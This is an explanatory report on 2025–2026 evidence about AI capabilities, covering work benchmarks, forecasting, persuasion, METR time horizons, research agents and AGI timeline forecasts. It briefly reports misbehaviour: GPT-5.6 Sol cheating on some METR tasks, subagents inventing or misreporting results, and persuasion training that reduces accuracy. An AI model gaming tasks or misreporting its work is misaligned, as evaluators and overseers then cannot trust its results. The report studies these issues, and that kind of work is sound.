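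The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

The gap between the two tests remains when the same model is tested on both. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons, but the model completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects.

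Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, which language models produce easily, while many RLI projects require an agent to operate design or editing software and notice what looks or sounds wrong. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model.

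Large projects also give an agent more chances to fail, so a moderate difference in reliability on each part can separate a model that seems professional from one that no client would hire. However, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that take people longer. They finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

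Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on all 240 projects, each of the 38 acceptable ones would have cost about $950, including the cost of the failures, compared with an average price of $583 for the human work. Someone would also have had to identify the acceptable projects.

Judging whether such work is acceptable is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that opened and inspected the files, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier agents. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it could still track relative progress, but a company that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work. Human experts also disagree with one another. GDPval's graders agreed on about 71% of comparisons,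 and an automated grader agreed with them about five percentage points less often.

The newest GDPval figures come from a variant, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which rates models with Elo, a rating system from chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings do not measure how often any of them would beat a professional.

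More capable models do not always do better at professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a leading position in it, but Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test, which corresponds to Astra winning about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Sol averaged 45, so Astra may have stopped too soon.

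Progress on text-based tasks seems to be broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks that a language model could attempt. They found mostly continuous improvement across many kinds of work, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. But even a perfect score on benchmarks such as GDPval and RLI would not mean that models could replace whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in these two benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. Employees often have to work out what a client needs before they can define the task.

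### Forecasting, where events decide

Forecasters also rely on judgement, but events eventually show how well they did. One common penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is smallest when p = q, so a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. This lets developers use past events as training problems. The second part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24, and one who says 30% has an expected penalty of 0.25. That difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that detecting it reliably would take about 750 such questions.

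Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on its benchmark had become statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches the news and combines forecasts from several models.

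Statistical parity means only that the data could not show a difference between AI and the superforecasters, and the human baseline was weak. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they also worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

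Copying is also a problem, because about half of the benchmark is built on questions from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market's current estimate for them. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between the two on these questions therefore partly means that neither has clearly improved on the market.

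Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, then combines each group's forecasts and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means they performed equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
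|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weak bots outnumbered the strong ones.

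An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that humans had taken the top two places in the spring, and that Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning in the summer at 15%.

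Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic beat every human and every bot except one called laertes, so laertes was evidently Liang's. Mantic and its rivals add research tools, data and tests on past events to general language models. Their success is therefore evidence about models combined with additions that people chose.

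The cup has limits as a test of expertise. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a contest has only about fifty questions, far fewer than the 750 in the earlier calculation. Entrants also scored better the longer their forecasts stayed close to the right answer, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. On a question about Colombia's presidential election, Mantic gained points by giving the eventual winner about a 40% chance early on, when the consensus was around 30%. One election can't show which estimate was better.

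Speed and cost are the bots' clearest advantages. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He now thinks such research can replace much of what human forecasters do by intuition, although the agents are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

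Institutions often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Such conditional questions are harder to forecast and score because only one of the alternatives will occur. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and that specialists still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters in November 2026. AI forecasts over several years are largely untested because capable AI forecasters are too new.

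The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, expect AI never to do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In terms of the formula, they think good human forecasters have already made the first part of the penalty small, so nearly all of the rest is chance. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would look the same if AI systems were on their way past the human level.

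### Persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. A June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, provides some evidence against it. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The prediction could still hold, because it covers only acts against people's own interests, and giving to charity is not obviously one. But among the skills that depend on people's reactions, this is the clearest case of AI surpassing specialists at their own job.

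Persuasion is easier to train than most professional work because donations and changes of opinion in a survey are easy to count. But neither measures whether the argument was true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that further training could raise a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and that the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. A model trained on whether it convinces people may get better at convincing them of false things. The same risk applies to training with any model judge or preference model that can give high ratings to confident but wrong answers.

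### Writing

Expert and ordinary readers can judge the same prose differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

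When the models worked only from instructions and examples, readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human passages. For writing quality, their odds ratio in favor of AI was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Other readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the readers with creative-writing training preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style. The researchers attribute much of the reversal to the new passages no longer having the clichés and other habits that had marked the earlier ones as AI writing.

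The extra training was ordinary imitation of text, the method that supposedly keeps a model less skilled than the people it learns from. The model outperformed the hired writers at copying a master's style, which is different from writing better than the master or finding a new style worth copying. A 450-word passage is also little evidence of whether a model can sustain a novel.

The disagreement between readers affects training as well as measurement. A preference model built from ordinary readers' choices might have scored the early passages fairly well, while one built from trained readers' choices would have pushed the writing model away from them. Developers therefore have to decide whose taste to train on, which they don't have to do with mathematical proofs.

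## Long projects and the choice of what to work on

In the tests described so far, someone else had chosen and defined the model's task. A person who runs a research project for months also has to pick the question, divide up the work, and decide whether a disappointing result calls for another attempt, a different method or a different question. A long project also has many more chances for mistakes, and a mistake in the first week can spoil everything built on it.

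### How errors add up

If each step of a project succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the whole, the chance of getting through 100 independent steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. People finish long projects anyway because they notice many of their mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and repairs a share s of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of completing n steps is

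(1 − e(1 − s))ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can take on a project ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. But some errors are much harder to notice than others. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, while an experiment on badly chosen data runs normally and gives a misleading result.

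### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task can get before models fail at it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as

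P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h/4^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, and a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

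A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips at each step, nearly all these tasks would have had mixed results. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from particular things the model can't do, which repeated attempts won't fix.

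In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, the longest its tasks could measure reliably.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a set of tasks extended to much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest new tasks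 are estimates, so these figures are less certain than the earlier ones.

A one-week horizon also doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR compares the people who did them to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start. Someone already familiar with the work would often be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

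Company data suggest that the difference is large. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon on real work at a few hours instead of a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, that the gap is widening. He says that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because researchers choose which jobs to give an agent and may give it harder ones as it improves. But success on real work matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a project.

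### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or roughly one and a half working days to five and a half years of full-time work.

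Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the agent may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50% for a strong model. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A better formula would not help much, because the set contains too few long tasks that the agent attempted honestly.

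### Giving agents a researcher's question

AI research is a useful test of whether models can run a project, because models are already good at the programming it requires. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables and spreadsheets is given data that no longer resemble the data it learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own computation, extra money for experiments and full access to the internet.

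The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more depth than ordinary conference reviewers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half the papers the first accepted.

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The lead agents caught all five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result.

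Even so, the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called going from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

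The two agents regularly sent drafts to a copy of the model acting as a conference referee. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In terms of the earlier formula, they fixed nearly all of their small errors but none of the large ones. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their computation budget unspent.

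Reasoning did help, since trial runs of the same model without it produced much worse writing and only a superficial reading of the literature. A different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, did little better. It found a more realistic dataset for the second question but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested an idea.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, and they say this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the results. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards a weak negative result. Newer models might do better. The study is still good evidence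 that, in mid-2026, AI agents could be strong at engineering without having good research judgement.

A contrasting experiment gave agents a score to improve. In the research that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, and the goal was to bring the stronger model as close as possible to the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. The measure was

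(result − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct answers − weak supervisor's result).

Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. An agent with a reliable score finds out quickly that an approach is failing, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work that out from written criticism.

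### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation.

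Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used a model to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was unclear. People also continued to set priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' text, but this is weak evidence about who did the planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

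Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that goes from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem and put the solution into use without human involvement.

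IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

A model may rate such work too generously. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance projects overrated the newest agents but not older ones, and a judge with that bias would exaggerate both the agents' current level and their progress over time. Anthropic's figure comes from rating office records, which is a different task, so it may not have the same error, but people would need to check a sample of the ratings to find out.

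METR provides a partial outside check, since it had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR research there advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The published report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

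### Judging which questions are worth pursuing

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and abandon bad ones "research taste". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests related to it from METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

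Anthropic has more encouraging results on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave Claude only the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether Claude's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

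Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so 64% does not mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. It might have done much worse at moments when they chose well. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of more than eight points. The test also concerns what to try in the next few hours, and a model could become very good at that and still be poor at deciding which problem to spend a year on.

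Developers could train taste with reinforcement learning if they had a reliable way to reward it. A project's importance may take years to emerge, and counting citations would favor fashionable subjects. Past research sessions with known outcomes, like those in Anthropic's test, could supply rewards for small decisions. For larger ones, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model able to judge research reliably could drive rapid progress. Their AI referee rejected the same two papers as the experts, but both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have done the same. Ratings like those in METR's design test would give GRPO no training signal if every design got the same mark. Finer grades could solve this if the graders could agree on which of two useless designs was closer to being useful.

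Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good taste. It also suggests that taste could be like explaining jokes, which models failed at first but later learned to do.

### People choosing, models answering

Models may not need taste to exceed experts at much of their work, because people could keep choosing the questions while models answer them better and faster than any person. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas come years apart. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and models do everything else, the researcher could direct up to 20 times as many projects.

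When ideas are easy to test, a model can also make up for poor taste by testing more of them. If 10% of an expert's ideas work and only 1% of a model's do, the model can find as many good ones by testing ten times as many. But the tests have to be accurate. The checker in the earlier example accepts 2% of wrong answers, so at a success rate of 1% it would pass about two bad ideas for every good one.

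The division of labour works best when the question stays fixed and an exact check exists. Mathematicians had already considered the Riemann hypothesis important for more than 160 years. Even there, Alpöge says he guided Claude towards the right setting for the proof. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts chose the questions, but the agents still failed because of decisions they had to make along the way, such as which data to use and when to start over. A person could make those decisions too, but would have to follow each project closely enough to know when one was needed, and so would have time for far fewer than 20 projects.

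## When experts expect the remaining thresholds to be crossed

Forecasters disagree about how long people will have to keep making such decisions. Several moved their dates much closer in November 2026, after METR published its findings on Anthropic and Alpöge published his proof. Forecasters disagree partly because they often mean very different systems by "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

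### What each forecast refers to

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg would accept a system as a minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams with full access spent months looking for a weak point without finding one.

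He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. He was still "comfortable" with the 2028 forecast in mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November, five days after the Riemann proof, he moved his date earlier, VentureBeat reports.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of the company, uses "AGI" for something closer to Legg's full version. His January 2026 definition, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), covers physical skill as well as every human cognitive ability up to the level of the greatest scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, not just prove an existing one. In January, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. By October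 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts.

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that passed could not have copied the theory, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a model today.

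The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two of its thresholds by what an AI company would choose, and avoids the word AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach either threshold and still do better by keeping its staff. The group's last threshold is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

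Companies define the thresholds in their own ways. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical of that forecast. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

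| Who and when | Threshold | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Marcus, June 2026 | AGI as Hassabis defined it in January | Not this decade |
| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028, since moved earlier |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
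| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |

A stricter definition could require AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast date would then depend on the last occupation in which AI reached that standard. A system that met the standard in 396 of 400 occupations would have changed most office work, but it would still fall short of the definition.

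Nearly everyone in the table works for an AI company or for a group concerned with AI's dangers. They know the technology well, and some can see unreleased models. But a company raising money benefits if investors think powerful AI is near, and people who expect it soon are more likely to join these organisations. The table is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general expect.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

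METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the largest revisions. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

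*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from these figures that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

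The group used several methods to forecast when that threshold would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads | Late 2027 |
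| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. Most rely on data from one company, and all assume that a recent trend will continue. The earliest date also depends on a doubtful assumption: in the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the models' poor results in METR's design test. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

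A small difference in today's speed-up can move such a forecast a long way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate the speed-up AI gives programmers by assuming that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T),

where U₀ is the speed-up today and T is the doubling time. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in both cases, its own contribution would be a speed-up of between 1.24 and 2.6. Going from one to the other takes 2.7 doublings. With a doubling time of six months, for example, that moves the forecast by about 16 months.

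Forecasters also have to choose what level counts as crossing the threshold. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. He had previously set it at three years and changed it to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. By August the group was looking for other methods, partly because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does.

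Mowshowitz accepts much of this evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The forecasts also depend on what companies and governments do. Amodei has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump opposed. If a slowdown happens, missing a 2027 date will be only weak evidence against the group's reasoning.

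### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further gains. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

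Individual work could be 12 times as fast even if overall progress is only 1.7 times as fast. By the same arithmetic as for software releases, this would happen if AI sped up about 45% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. The unchanged part might include waiting for experiments to run and deciding which to run next. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and an informal poll can't rule that out.

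Other companies describe something similar. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, credits its faster progress to AI that helps develop the next models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). But all these companies have an interest in saying so, and outsiders can check little of it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of publicly released models can be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

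METR did see the internal data, but it says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

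Naam makes the best case against rapid self-acceleration. He calculates that on real research work, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend using the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

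A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would reach the level those estimates give for today in about 20 months. Naam's case for a longer delay therefore depends more on his claim that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than performance on benchmarks than on the size of the gap.

He also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This directly challenges METR's guess of 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

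METR's and Naam's figures can both be right because they measure different things. METR estimates how fast people and AI progress together, while Naam looks at what AI reliably finishes alone. An AI that often fails can still double a team's output if the team notices the failures quickly. METR's report is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. Naam's figures are a stronger objection to forecasts that AI will replace researchers in 2027, because replacing them requires AI to succeed without anyone catching its mistakes.

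### Whether skill spreads beyond work that is easy to check

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Clean tasks have precise instructions and quick feedback, while messy ones involve other people, changing goals and consequences that emerge slowly. AI systems have struggled with messy tasks in experiments such as managing a real café and shop.

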